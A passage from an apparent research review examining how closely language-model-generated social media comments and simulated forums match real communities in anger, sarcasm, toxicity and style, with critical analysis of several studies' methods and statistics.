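Read this way, the study matches the others in finding that chat models show less anger than people, but it adds little evidence for this. Although Jain and colleagues posted it in August 2026, it tests a model from Google's first Gemini generation on one heavily moderated subreddit. The t-statistics also grow with the number of comments, so they do not show how large the differences are. The model's comment and the real one matched on whether anger was present in 53.8 percent of cases, so the two rates of anger differ by at most about 46 percentage points. Jain and colleagues say the pattern was the same when the model could see only the comments before the gap, but their table of test results has no entries for joy or anger in that version.

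### One voice or many

A model can write comments that are too mild for every community and still make them harsher for rougher communities. GPT-4 Turbo did this to some extent in the election study. The posts and user histories in r/The_Donald were more negative than those in r/HillaryClinton, and so were the generated comments, whether or not the model was given a real user's history. This is some evidence that chat models don't use the same polite register in every forum.

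In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) tested this on a much larger scale, with 207 subreddits. Their benchmark, CARE, contains 9,947 highly upvoted comments on news articles about COVID-19 from 2020. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview write one comment for each of 2,194 posts with three different prompts. The first asked for a Reddit-style comment without naming a community, the second named the subreddit, and the third also gave the subreddit's description of itself and told the model to reason about the community before writing. GPT-5 then described the tone of every comment, real or generated, with a single adjective.

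In the real comments, 22.2 percent of the adjectives were "sarcastic." The table compares the models with that figure and shows how often the tone of a generated comment appeared among the real comments on the same post.

| Prompt | Sarcastic, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sarcastic, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tone matches post, 2.5 Pro | Tone matches post, 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No community | 37.3% | 35.1% | 36% | 31% |
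| Subreddit named | 30.2% | 28.4% | 35% | 34% |
| Description and reasoning added | 22.2% | 22.5% | 31% | 31% |

When the prompt did not name a community, both models were far more sarcastic than real commenters. Imitating popular comments would not explain this, because only 23.6 percent of posts had a sarcastic top comment. With the fullest prompt, the overall amount of sarcasm was almost exactly right, but the models matched their tone to individual news posts no better than before, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so less often.

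Both models were also too negative about news that people had taken neutrally or well. Some such error is inevitable, since even randomly chosen tones are too negative on these posts. But random tones are also too positive on posts that people disliked, by 0.46 on the study's attitude score. The models' average error on those posts was close to zero, so their errors leaned negative overall.

The generated comments were also less varied in tone. GPT-5 used 328 different adjectives to describe the tone of the real comments, but there were several real comments for every generated one. A fairer comparison uses only the top real comment under each post, which gives 206 adjectives, compared with 112 to 139 for each model's comments.

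Naming the subreddit helped the models tell communities apart. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rank correlation between real and simulated attitudes across posts rose from 0.13 to 0.34, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The top real comment scored 0.57. An earlier version of the study, *Modeling Community Attitude through Reaction Tone*, concluded more bluntly that community prompts alone do not make a simulation more faithful.

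When Wen and colleagues added the subreddit's name to the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the tone of 95 communities better and 75 worse, while Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 79 better and 85 worse. They see this as a sign that prompting serves some communities at the expense of others, but chance could explain much of the pattern. Each subreddit has only about eleven posts, with one generated comment per post, so a single lucky or unlucky comment changes a community's score by about nine points. Running the same prompt twice would show how many communities' scores rise or fall by chance.

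Recognizing what a community likes is a related skill. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could distinguish comments in the top 5 percent of their community by votes from those in the bottom 70 percent. They used 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, split evenly between the two groups. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best prompted model, GPT-4o with a description of the community and the parent comment, scored 0.62. Small classifiers trained separately on each community averaged up to 0.74.

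With a simple prompt, the chat models failed to recognize more than 80 percent of the popular comments. The wording of the question exaggerates this failure, because it asked whether a comment was in the community's top 5 percent. That implies "yes" should be a rare answer, but half of the test comments qualified. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's errors and found that it marked comments down for swearing, for being short and for making jokes that only members would understand. The model dismissed such jokes as irrelevant, though gaming communities liked them.

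Ranking comments from least to most toxic was slightly worse than chance at predicting which ones people liked, with a score of 0.45. A model that avoids all rudeness in its comments may therefore leave out some of what members enjoy.

However, the study suggests that the communities have a good deal in common. The best type of classifier scored 0.74 when trained on each community separately and 0.73 when trained on all 15 together. Separate training should have helped more if every subreddit had entirely different tastes.

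### Why the anger fades

Assistant training is the most common explanation. Cirulli and colleagues suggest that models designed to be helpful are less likely to disagree, and Goyal and colleagues blame safety training that equates "desirable" with "sanitized." Some evidence supports this explanation. In the climate study, the drift towards neutral was stronger when models replied as chatbots than when they continued a post as its author. Pagan and colleagues also found base models harder to detect than chat models. But none of the studies of emotion compared a base model with its own chat version, so it remains possible that filtering had already made the training data milder.

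Assistant training also cannot simply suppress negative emotion, because the two Gemini models in CARE had that training and were still too sarcastic. The results make more sense if chat models exaggerate whatever they associate with the role they have been given. They would then make an assistant calm, a disabled person introducing themselves inspiring, a patient frightened and a Reddit user sarcastic. Nobody has tested this idea directly. One way would be to ask the same model to write about the same event as an assistant, as a Reddit user and as a member of a subreddit known for its kindness.

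**Refusal to write hostile content** probably accounts for the missing threats and slurs, and for some of the missing profanity. It does not explain why GPT-4 Turbo rarely disagreed politely with a presidential candidate's supporters, or why the simulated disabled users rarely said they had a bad day, since no safety rule forbids either. Outright refusals can also distort the scores. Saha and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo responded to some distressed posts by saying it was unable to help. A word list would find no anger in these refusals, but the model had not really attempted a reply.

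**Prompts that lack context** explain some failures. In CARE, more information about the community reduced sarcasm to the real level. The type of information matters too. *Back in Style* (2026), which tests how well models simulate chatbot users, compares prompts that name a type of person with prompts that define how the person writes. It ranks the simulated people by how often they should use a feature, such as internet acronyms, and by how often they do. When GPT-5 mini was given a definition instead of only a type of person, the correlation between the two rankings rose from zero to 0.84 for acronyms and from −0.13 to 0.49 for capital letters. A prompt such as "write like a gamer" may therefore fail even when the model could follow "use acronyms and write some words in capitals."

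Giving a model more context does not remove all of these differences. In the election study, GPT-4 Turbo had the whole thread and a year of the user's comments, but it still produced almost no opposition. The fullest prompt in CARE corrected the total amount of sarcasm, but the sarcasm appeared under the wrong posts.

Classifiers that misread slang can make a model that never swears look too mild, but they are unlikely to explain the largest gaps. GPT-4 Turbo used 90 percent fewer anger words than members of the mental-health communities. If all of the model's anger words were genuine, nine in ten of the members' anger words would have to be misread for the true rates to be equal. Some other differences, such as the drop in "I" and "me," can be measured without understanding slang.

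Misreading could also inflate the gap between models and members in CARE, because GPT-5 may recognize a model's obvious sarcasm more easily than a member's in-joke. Three annotators accepted about 96 percent of GPT-5's labels in a sample of one real comment from each subreddit, but the researchers report no such check for generated comments.

### Models released in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared anger, joy or sadness in real comments and in text from any model released since July. Desai and colleagues tested recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but only on recognizing machine-written text. Most of the evidence for muted anger comes from much older models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Gemma 2.

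The newest model in the direct comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was too sarcastic and too negative rather than too mild. CARE also used a different kind of prompt from the older studies, so it is not yet clear whether newer models have overcorrected. Running the CARE prompts on GPT-4 Turbo, and the mental-health posts on a current model, would show whether the models have changed or only the prompts.

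## Bringing generated comments closer to a community

Chat models usually write with less anger than the people they imitate. Researchers have tried to close this gap by giving the models more information, training them further, or discarding most of their output. The effect of each method suggests what was missing. If a few examples of a person's writing remove a difference, the model could already write that way but needed examples, whereas if only further training removes it, the model's tendencies were too strong for a prompt to override.

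### Models tuned on a community before 2025

Fine-tuning was the first method used. In 2022, CommunityLM fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on tweets by Democrats and another on tweets by Republicans, then used the two models to estimate each party's opinions. The same year, Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained a model called GPT-4chan on posts from 4chan's notoriously hostile politics board and let it post there. CommunityLM studied opinions and GPT-4chan was mainly a stunt, so they provide little evidence about tone.

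In *Bubble up*, Zarcone and Kopf (2023) trained small models to rewrite neutral sentences in the style of a subreddit. For each subreddit, they used the 150 comments that GPT-2 predicted least accurately, so the models learned from the community's least typical comments. As training went on, the rewritten sentences moved further from standard English but kept less of the original meaning. An untrained model that tended to copy the neutral sentence unchanged scored best at preserving meaning.

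*Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) compared fine-tuned and prompted models on tweets from several online communities. For most communities, the fine-tuned model's tweets were closer to the real ones in both emotion and toxicity. This result gave some reason to expect that fine-tuning would work better than prompting.

### Descriptions, examples and context

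Pagan and colleagues tested this expectation more rigorously by adding one kind of help at a time. After each addition, they measured how often a trained classifier could tell the models' replies from real ones.

| Addition | Change in the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Description of the user | None, or a slight rise |
| Ten of the user's past replies | Down about 2 to 6 points |
| Related material from the user's earlier posts | Down another 2 to 10 points |
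| Fine-tuning | Down for some models, up for others |

The best combination for each model lowered the classifier's accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points, and in a few cases by 15 to 20. The classifier was still about 75 to 85 percent accurate on comments from the base models, which were the hardest to detect.

A second study suggests why descriptions had so little effect. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026), three small chat models predicted how 650 people would reply to posts on X. The models received a biography of the user, up to 29 of the user's past exchanges, both, or neither. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in English, before and after fine-tuning on other users' replies. Length is the ratio of the generated reply's length to the real one's, and distance is how much the two differ in meaning, with 0 as identical.

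| What the model received | Length, before | Length, after | Distance, before | Distance, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the post | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 4.9 | 0.9 | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| Past exchanges | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Both | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.420 | 0.397 |

The biography brought the untuned model's replies closer to what the person meant, but they were still almost five times too long. A biography can suggest what someone believes, but it doesn't show that people on X often answer in half a line. About five past exchanges were enough to correct the length.

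Pagan and colleagues asked for one-sentence replies, so length cannot fully explain their results. But punctuation, capital letters and word choice are also easier to copy from examples than to work out from a description. Much of the gap that examples close is therefore probably in form and has little to do with emotion.

### Why fine-tuning gives mixed results

In Pagan and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning mainly helped the chat models and often made the base models easier to detect. Münker and colleagues report a more consistent benefit. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 5,000 examples each in English and German, and in both languages its replies came closer to real ones on all four groups of features they measured. The largest gain was in how the replies clustered by meaning, where similarity to human replies rose from 0.80 to 0.97 in German and from 0.90 to 0.96 in English. Topic and emotion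 scores started high and rose by only 0.01 or 0.02.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Qwen3 8B is a chat model, so fine-tuning can remove assistant habits that a base model doesn't have. Pagan and colleagues also fine-tuned last, when the models already had examples and context. In the table above, the tuned model that saw only the post did about as well as the untuned model with a biography and past exchanges (0.418 against 0.420). Fine-tuning and examples seem to teach much the same thing, so whichever comes second adds less.

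Fine-tuning can also produce a reply that is plausible for X but doesn't match the real user's mood. Schwager and colleagues give an example in which someone complains about a meeting that could have been an email. The real user laughed and wrote, "Story of my life." The untuned model's reply was sympathetic, while the tuned model's was "You should be grateful you have a job."

If fine-tuning mostly teaches a model how people write on a platform, it may teach little about any one community. *RedditPersona* (Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check this. The researchers collected 16 million comments from 112 subreddits related to city life and fine-tuned six versions of a small IBM model, Granite 4.1 3B. For five versions, they sorted users into communities, for example by subreddit or by topic, and labelled each reply with its community. They trained the sixth on all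 the comments without these labels.

Before tuning, the distance between the model's mix of positive and negative replies and the real mix was 0.30, where 0 means identical. Tuning reduced it to between 0.07 and 0.11 in the five community versions and to 0.09 in the version without labels. Nearly all the improvement in sentiment therefore seems to come from learning how Reddit users write in general, although the unlabelled version's score is based on only 200 replies.

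The community versions learned some local differences. Ghaffari and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of ten communities a generated reply was for. Its F1 was 0.26 when communities were defined by subreddit and only 0.13 when they were defined by similar writing, compared with about 0.10 for guessing. But the subreddit version was less like real text overall. It scored 0.08 on MAUVE, which measures how far two collections of text overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, while the similar-writing version scored 0.21.

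Caricature could produce this pattern. If a model overused a subreddit's favourite words, its comments would be easy to match to that subreddit but unlike the real ones. Running the same classifier on real comments would help to test this, because caricatures should be easier to identify. Ghaffari and colleagues don't report that result, so the generated replies could have too much local character or too little.

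### The emotional differences that remain

Pagan and colleagues' best combination of methods removed many of the differences in topic and emotion between generated and human replies. On X, the number of word-list themes on which models often differed from people fell from 15–20 to seven, and only three of the nine models still differed on any of them. Replies on Reddit improved less. Some models still differed from people in positive emotion on X and Bluesky, and in negative emotion on Reddit.

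After the improvements, the classifier relied less on hashtags and emoji on X, and average word length became its most useful clue on all three platforms. Toxicity moved into the top three on X and Reddit. Because the ranking measures relative importance, toxicity can move up when hashtags stop helping the classifier, even if the difference in toxicity hasn't grown. As before, the ranking doesn't show whether the models were too mild or too hostile.

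### Reactions to Spanish news

*Evaluating the Realism of LLM-powered Social Agents* (Buitrago López, Ortega Pastor et al., May 2026) used 5,631 news items that five Spanish newspapers published in January 2021, along with 58,555 reactions that people had posted on the newspapers' websites or on X. Five models then wrote one reply for every real reaction, each time playing an invented person with an age, a job, interests and personality traits.

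Because some models might refuse to react to sensitive news, the researchers used versions with weakened refusals where necessary. They then fine-tuned all five models on 16,567 posts and replies, some from the same collection of news reactions and the rest from Bluesky. This training data did not include the news items used in the test.

The table shows the results before and after fine-tuning. Human annotators marked 4.03 percent of replies in the real collection as hateful. The sentiment columns give the smallest share of a model's replies whose label (positive, neutral or negative) would have to change to match the real mix.

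| Model | Hateful, before | Hateful, after | Sentiment mismatch, before | Sentiment mismatch, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002% | 0.01% | 19.8% | 19.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 5.5% | 31.1% | 5.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.01% | 0.04% | 18.0% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3 | 0.002% | 2.6% | 54.7% | 8.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0% | 0.02% | 84.4% | 16.9% |

Before fine-tuning, the most hateful model produced six hateful replies out of 58,555. People's replies were 63 percent negative, compared with 67 percent for Llama and 71 percent for Mistral Small, while GPT-OSS's replies were 93 percent positive. Llama's and Mistral Small's replies were therefore more negative than people's but less hateful, and a study that measured only sentiment would have found these two models too harsh.

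Refusals cannot explain all of this, given the weakened versions. The prompt may have contributed, since it suggested expressing enthusiasm, curiosity, doubt and surprise but did not mention anger.

The comparison of hate rates has a flaw. People labelled the real replies, but a classifier labelled the generated ones, and in tests on real replies it found only 46 percent of the hateful ones. The test figures also imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.9 percent of the harmless ones. Applied to a collection in which 4.03 percent of replies are hateful, it would flag

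0.46 × 4.03% + 0.009 × 95.97% ≈ 2.7%

On this scale, the fine-tuned Qwen3's rate of 2.6 percent was very close to the real one, and Mistral 7B produced about twice as much hate as people did. Buitrago López and colleagues instead describe Qwen3 as falling short and Mistral 7B as overshooting by about a third. The corrected figures assume that the classifier makes the same mistakes on generated text as on real text, which nobody has checked. The 4.03 percent comes from a larger collection of 337,807 replies, so the rate among the 58,555 in the test could differ.

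At the same error rates, the classifier would have mistakenly flagged about 500 of 58,555 harmless replies written by people. It flagged at most six replies from any untuned model, so these models also avoided the rough but harmless language that triggers false alarms.

Mistral 7B's excess of hateful language may come from its training data rather than from a tendency of the model itself. The researchers gave particular attention to hateful examples when they assembled the data, because such language is rare in chat models. They could test this explanation by training the same model on data with the real proportion of hate.

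The failures are also hard to interpret. Llama and Mistral Small became more varied in wording, so the training did affect them, but their sentiment and rates of hate barely changed. GPT-OSS changed a lot, but mostly for the worse. It became highly repetitive, with the share of distinct four-word sequences in its output falling from 81 to 19 percent. Its mix of sentiment moved closer to that of the real comments largely because it kept writing similar negative replies.

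The researchers compared only overall rates of hateful replies, so even Qwen3, which matched closely, could have put its hateful replies under stories that people had discussed calmly.

### Does sounding human cost accuracy?

Pagan and colleagues found that as replies became harder to detect, they also moved further from what the real user had said. On Reddit, the median similarity in meaning fell from 0.25 with only a persona to 0.20 with the best combination of methods. It fell from 0.18 to 0.16 on X, and from 0.34 to either 0.28 or 0.26 on Bluesky (the paper's text and a figure caption give different values). The researchers conclude that sounding human and staying close to the original meaning are competing goals.

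Their test compares each generated reply with one real reply, so the target is the score a second real reply would get, not 1. Yu and colleagues found that two real comments in the same Reddit thread had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.30, depending on the domain. This range is a rough guide because they used different software to measure meaning, and the scales may not match exactly. Still, 0.20 is within the range for real comments.

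A single real reply also favours bland answers. Represent every reply as an arrow of length 1, and measure the similarity of two replies by multiplying their arrows (the dot product). Let μ be the average of the arrows for all the replies that people might give to a post. Then

average similarity of two people's replies = |μ|²

average similarity of a person's reply to one pointing in the direction of μ = |μ|

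Since |μ| is less than 1, the second figure is always higher. If two people's replies have an average similarity of 0.20, a reply in the exact middle of the human replies would score √0.20, or about 0.45. A model could more than double its score by always giving the middle reply, though perhaps no sentence lies exactly there. So the fall from 0.25 to 0.20 might mean that the models had stopped giving average replies and begun to vary as people do.

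Models tend to repeat themselves. In *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026), each model answered the same chat message 100 times without seeing the earlier conversation. The average similarity between two replies by the same model was 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.44 to 0.60 for replies by different models. But the replies were not similar to human ones, so the models' usual answer was not the human average. The derivation shows how the scores could fall without any loss of accuracy, but it does not show that this happened.

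The 20 drafts that each model wrote of every reply are better evidence against a conflict between looking human and matching the real reply's meaning. Pagan and colleagues chose the draft closest in meaning to the real reply, and separately used a classifier to choose the one that looked most human, which lowered detectability by a further 5 to 10 points for most models. The two rules picked the same draft 5 to 10 percent of the time. Two unrelated rules would pick the same draft 5 percent of the time by chance, and the rate would be lower still if human-looking drafts tended to be wrong in meaning. The small overlap therefore doesn't support Pagan and colleagues' conclusion that a draft can rarely be good in both ways.

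Choosing the most human-looking drafts also barely reduced similarity in meaning. On Reddit, the median was 0.19, about the same as without selection.

Schwager and colleagues found that style and meaning can improve together. In English, fine-tuning brought all three models closer to the real replies in length, wording and meaning. In German, the wording improved but the meaning hardly changed, and in Luxembourgish the meaning got worse, with Llama's distance rising from 0.579 to 0.605. They suggest that the models' grasp of Luxembourgish was too weak for more than surface imitation. If so, the trade-off depends on the model's ability in the language. They did not test detectability, so their study does not repeat the original comparison.

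The evidence for a real conflict is weak. It lacks a measure of how similar two people's replies to the same post are, scored with the same software. That similarity would still be a slightly low target for Pagan and colleagues, because their models were imitating particular users, whose opinions are more predictable than a stranger's. The fall in similarity matters less for a study of a community's tone, since a reply can differ from one member's and still be typical of the group.

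### Planning a thread before writing it

All of these methods work on one reply at a time, so they cannot stop ten commenters from making the same point. ThreadPDG, the generator by Yu and colleagues that starts from a real thread, plans the whole discussion first. One planner divides it into branches, each with a top-level comment and all the replies below it. A second planner, prompted to keep weak comments weak and not to turn jokes or questions into advice, writes an instruction for every comment. The writer produces up to three drafts from such plans, and the system assembles the final thread from the best branches.

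To choose branches, the system picks another real thread at random and uses its scores as targets. It then looks for the combination of branches with the lowest value of

J = Σ wₘ ((xₘ − tₘ) / IQRₘ)²

For each measure m, x is the score of the assembled thread, t is the target and w is a fixed weight. IQR, the spread of the middle half of real threads, puts all the measures on a common scale. Because each generated thread has a different target, the collection should vary about as much as real threads do.

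With the two stronger models, ThreadPDG passed 58 to 100 percent of ThreadBench's twelve measures, depending on the domain. It passed far fewer with GPT-4o mini. Much of this success depends on having several drafts. The table gives the total passes across all eight domains, out of a possible 96. Two samples of real threads would pass about 91.

| Drafts | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-4o mini |
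|---|---|---|---|
| One | 44 | 46 | 22 |
| Up to two | 67 | 71 | 23 |
| Up to three | 78 | 78 | 27 |

For each of the stronger models, 15 of these passes come from the two measures of the copied reply tree. Without those measures, a single draft passed 29 of 80 with GPT-5.4 mini and 31 of 80 with DeepSeek, and selection raised both to 63. The simulators OASIS and SynthPAI passed very little, so planning alone brings threads noticeably closer to real ones, but a single planned draft still fails most of the measures it does not copy.

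The final result is hard to interpret because drafts are selected on the same measures later used to score them. Even though the system never sees the test threads, its comments are likely to resemble the community's more closely on those measures than in other ways. The best check would be to leave some measures out of the selection and see whether the generated threads still pass them.

Some traits outside the twelve measures do match those of real threads. In both ThreadPDG and real threads, about 6 percent of comments open by agreeing and 5 percent hedge. Contractions, questions and links are also about as common as in real comments. These similarities are evidence that the threads improved beyond the selected measures, though some may come from the planner, which reads the real comments and can copy their mix of agreement and doubt.

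Tone remains the weakest part. Politeness, neutrality, impoliteness and disagreement make up a third of the measures but account for 22 of the 36 failures by the two stronger models. GPT-5.4 mini failed on the share of polite comments in seven of the eight domains. The writer's instructions may be part of the cause. They direct it to criticize products, claims or processes but never a person, so its threads cannot reproduce a forum where users insult each other.

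The example about whether a monitor is better than a TV shows how tone can get lost between the plan and the comment. In the real thread, someone recommends a monitor for "low latency and high refresh rate," and another user answers, "Don't make me google those words, please." In the ThreadPDG version, the reply is "What jargon exactly?" It keeps the subject and position of the original reply but loses the joke.

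### What 78.7 percent means

Yu and colleagues also showed 240 pairs of threads to 436 people. Each pair had a real thread and a generated one on the same post, and readers picked the thread they thought was real or answered that they could not tell. The researchers counted a pair as "not distinguished" if more readers picked the generated thread or could not tell than picked the real one. By this rule, readers failed to distinguish 78.7 percent of ThreadPDG's pairs, 61.1 percent of OASIS's and 58.7 percent of SynthPAI's.

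The rule favors the generators. Suppose 15 people judge a pair, and seven choose the real thread, four choose the generated one and four cannot tell. Correct choices outnumber wrong ones by almost two to one, yet the pair counts as not distinguished because the eight people who chose wrongly or could not tell outnumber the seven who chose correctly. The figure is therefore not comparable with the 61 percent accuracy in the side-by-side test by Bouleimen and colleagues, where readers had to choose.

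The other two simulators' scores call for caution. OASIS threads fooled most readers by this standard, even though their commenters never answer each other and often make the same point. ThreadPDG's lead of about 18 points over OASIS is probably not due to chance, although each system's score comes from at most 80 pairs. The lead is evidence that planned threads look more natural than OASIS threads, but weaker evidence that readers cannot tell planned threads from real ones.

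## Simulating a whole forum

Unlike ThreadPDG, an LLM-agent simulation doesn't need a real thread to start from. It is an artificial forum or network in which language-model agents play all the users, and its threads grow as the agents read and answer each other. Networks open to AI agents, such as Chirper, also contain many machine-written posts, but in a simulation the researcher sets every rule and can rerun the same month with a different feed. This makes simulations attractive for studying what causes hostility, provided the hostility does not simply come from the model.

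### How a simulation runs

Tomašević and colleagues simulated Voat's technology forum in a paper first posted in August 2025 and since revised. Their simulation has three parts. A server stores the users, posts and votes. An engine advances the clock hour by hour and selects which agents are active. A language model generates the agents' choices and text.

The model is Dolphin Mistral 24B, which writes hostile text without the usual refusals. The researchers chose it to avoid the politeness of ordinary chat models. Those models often drift into agreement in simulated discussions, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers.

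Each agent starts with a persona. The Voat personas specify an age, an education level, two to five interests such as cybersecurity or electric vehicles, and one of four right-of-centre political leanings, chosen to resemble the forum's real users. They also include a toxicity setting, which is "absolutely no" for 80 percent of agents, "no" for 15 percent and "moderately" for 5 percent. Each agent also has a limit of one to ten actions per visit, and low limits are far more common than high ones.

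Active agents on the simulated Voat all draw on the same feed, except that each agent's own posts are left out of its feed. The feed ranks posts from the last four days by their total number of reactions, counting likes and dislikes equally.

For each action, the engine gives the agent three options, one of which is always to do nothing. The engine draws the other two at random from reading (weight 40), searching (10), commenting (6), sharing a link (6) and writing a post (0.5). If it draws them one after the other in proportion to these weights, commenting is an option about 30 percent of the time and writing a post less than 3 percent. How much agents write therefore depends on the engine as well as on the model.

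If the agent chooses to comment, the engine picks a post at random from those the feed recommends and fetches up to three earlier messages from the thread. It puts these and the agent's persona into a prompt, and the model writes a short reply. The engine uses another prompt to determine whether the agent likes or dislikes the post. Agents can also answer recent mentions of their name without using their budget. In an example from Tomašević and colleagues, an agent shares an article about battery technology at 10 a.m., reads one thread, and returns at 5 p.m. to comment on another.

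These agents have no memory of their own. The server keeps track of their interests and stores the threads, but an agent cannot recall what it wrote an hour ago unless that message is among the three in its prompt, so it cannot hold a grudge from one thread to the next. Other simulations give agents some memory. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) begins each visit with a summary of the agent's previous one.

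### Thirty simulated months against thirty real ones

Tomašević and colleagues compared their 30 simulated months with 30 real months of the forum. They scored toxicity with a classifier trained to detect implicit hate speech.

| Monthly average | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| Opening posts | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Toxicity score, all texts | 0.143 | 0.119 |
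| Toxicity score, opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Toxicity score, comments | 0.161 | 0.189 |

The simulated forum's numbers of users and posts are close to the real forum's, but the researchers had used the real forum's data to set the simulation's growth and activity. Overall toxicity is about a fifth higher than in the real forum, so by that measure alone the simulation is slightly too hostile.

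The last two rows show a much larger error. The agents' opening posts were about 3.8 times as toxic as real ones, while their comments were about 0.85 times as toxic as real comments. Comments were about six times as toxic as opening posts on the real forum, but only 1.4 times as toxic in the simulation.

The overall average hides this because it adds the two layers together, each weighted by its share of the texts:

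simulation: 0.396 × 0.116 + 0.604 × 0.161 ≈ 0.143

Voat: 0.437 × 0.031 + 0.563 × 0.189 ≈ 0.120

With the real forum's mix of posts and comments, the agents' more toxic posts would raise average toxicity by about 0.037 and their milder comments would lower it by about 0.016, so the errors would partly cancel. If the simulated opening posts had scored 0.055 instead of 0.116, the overall average would have matched Voat's exactly, even though the posts would still have been 1.8 times as toxic as real ones and the comments still too mild.

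Tomašević and colleagues suspect that the personas, the prompts for opening posts and the supplied links encourage confrontational openings. Part of the gap may also arise because the model writes a commentary on the article when an agent shares a link, whereas people on such forums often submit just a headline and the link. The researchers could check this by having agents submit headlines too. The classifier may also contribute, since its training examples were machine-generated and it may recognize hostility more easily in a model's writing than in a person's.

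The simulation did better on the spread of scores. Half of its texts scored below 0.01, and 12.6 percent scored above 0.5. Most were calm and a minority were clearly hostile, much as on the real forum.

The simulation spread posting too evenly across users. In a typical real month, the most active 1 percent of users, about six people, wrote 30 percent of the opening posts. In the simulation, the top 1 percent wrote only 5 percent, probably because the action budgets stop any agent from dominating. No agent could therefore set the tone of the front page, as a few prolific users can on a real forum.

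### What changed the toxicity and what did not

Tomašević and colleagues ran shorter, ten-day simulations, changing one setting at a time to find out which ones mattered. Neutral personas reduced average toxicity by 46.7 percent and roughly halved the share of texts with toxicity scores above 0.5. Removing only the political leanings reduced toxicity by 17.3 percent, which was within the range of random variation. Making the model's word choices more or less random had little effect.

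The 46.7 percent drop in toxicity with neutral personas does not apply directly to the main simulation. It comes from ten-day runs with about five active agents a day, compared with 37 in the full months, and a baseline toxicity of 0.459, more than three times the full months' 0.143. With neutral personas, toxicity in the ten-day runs was still about 0.245, twice the real forum's level. The personas therefore account for a large part of the hostility in these runs, but the rest must come from the model, the prompts or the links.

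The researchers also tested whether threads became more hostile as they went on. Toxicity correlated weakly (0.122) with a message's depth in the thread, which could mean that arguments escalated or only that comments were more toxic than the posts above them. To separate these possibilities, the researchers shuffled the depths many times and recalculated the correlation. It fell between 0.121 and 0.127 in 95 percent of shuffles, so the difference between posts and comments explained the whole correlation. The test found no sign of escalation, but threads averaged only about 1.5 comments, which left little room for it. The test covered only simulated threads, so it does not show whether arguments on Voat escalated.

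People who talk to each other tend to pick up each other's wording, and the agents did so briefly. The study measured this with convergence entropy, which is lower when the words of one message are easier to predict from those of another. It rose from 0.272 for neighbouring messages to 0.279 for messages two turns apart and 0.287 for those three or more turns apart. Each agent saw at most three earlier messages, so Tomašević and colleagues conclude that the similarity lasted only as long as the text stayed in the prompt.

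The figures fit that conclusion only roughly. Similarity has already levelled off at three turns back, although that message is still in the prompt, and the figure for four or more turns back comes from little data. Similarity might instead fade with distance. Letting agents see six messages instead of three would test this, since the levelling off should come later if the prompt limit causes it.

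In the same data, agents seem to have had no personal style. When two agents take turns, an agent's previous message is always two turns back. The entropy for messages by the same agent was 0.279, the same as the figure for messages two turns apart. An agent's comments therefore resembled its own earlier ones no more than their distance apart would predict. Regular users of a real forum often have a recognizable voice, which helps make the community's tone familiar to its members.

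### Echo chambers on a minimal platform

While the Voat study tested whether a simulation resembles one forum, Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, investigated what causes the problems of social media in general. They built a simple platform where 500 agents could post about news headlines, repost and follow each other. GPT-4o mini played the agents, whose personas came from the American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters. They ran the simulation five times, for 10,000 steps each.

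The agents mostly followed members of their own party. The study measures this with the E–I index, where E is the number of links between the parties and I the number within them:

E–I index = (E − I) / (E + I)

On average over the five runs, about 8 percent of links crossed party lines. This gives a score of −0.84, where −1 means nobody follows the other party and 0 means half of all links cross party lines. Attention was also concentrated. The top 10 percent of users had 75 to 80 percent of all followers, and 10 percent of posts received 90 percent of the reposts.

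The third result is much weaker. Agents with stronger partisan views had slightly more followers, with an average correlation of 0.11 and a range from 0.01 to 0.14 across the runs. At the average correlation, partisanship accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in followers. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that the effect is modest, but they list the amplification of extreme voices among the problems that their platform reproduces. The study based partisanship on the survey answers behind each persona and did not measure how angry the posts were.

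The researchers then tried six changes to the platform, including showing more posts by political opponents, hiding follower counts and promoting posts that scored high for empathy and reasoning. None solved all three problems. Promoting empathetic posts raised the share of links between the parties to only about 13 percent, and showing more of opponents' posts barely changed it. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may come from the basic design of networks that grow through emotional sharing.

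They also write that these problems arose without recommendation algorithms, but half of the basic feed consisted of popular posts by people the agent did not follow. Replacing these with the newest posts cut the largest follower count from about 203 to 56, so the feed's ranking caused much of the concentration of followers. The change did not reduce the division between the parties, so that division is better evidence that ranking isn't the cause, though it doesn't establish whether the platform is.

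### Does the platform cause it, or the model?

Language models are trained on many hostile threads, as well as journalism and research about echo chambers and toxic platforms. A model told to play a partisan on social media may reproduce that material, whatever the platform's design. The simulation would then seem to explain hostility while only repeating the model's training data. Tomašević and colleagues call this the circularity objection and trace it to *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, the earlier review by Larooij and Törnberg themselves.

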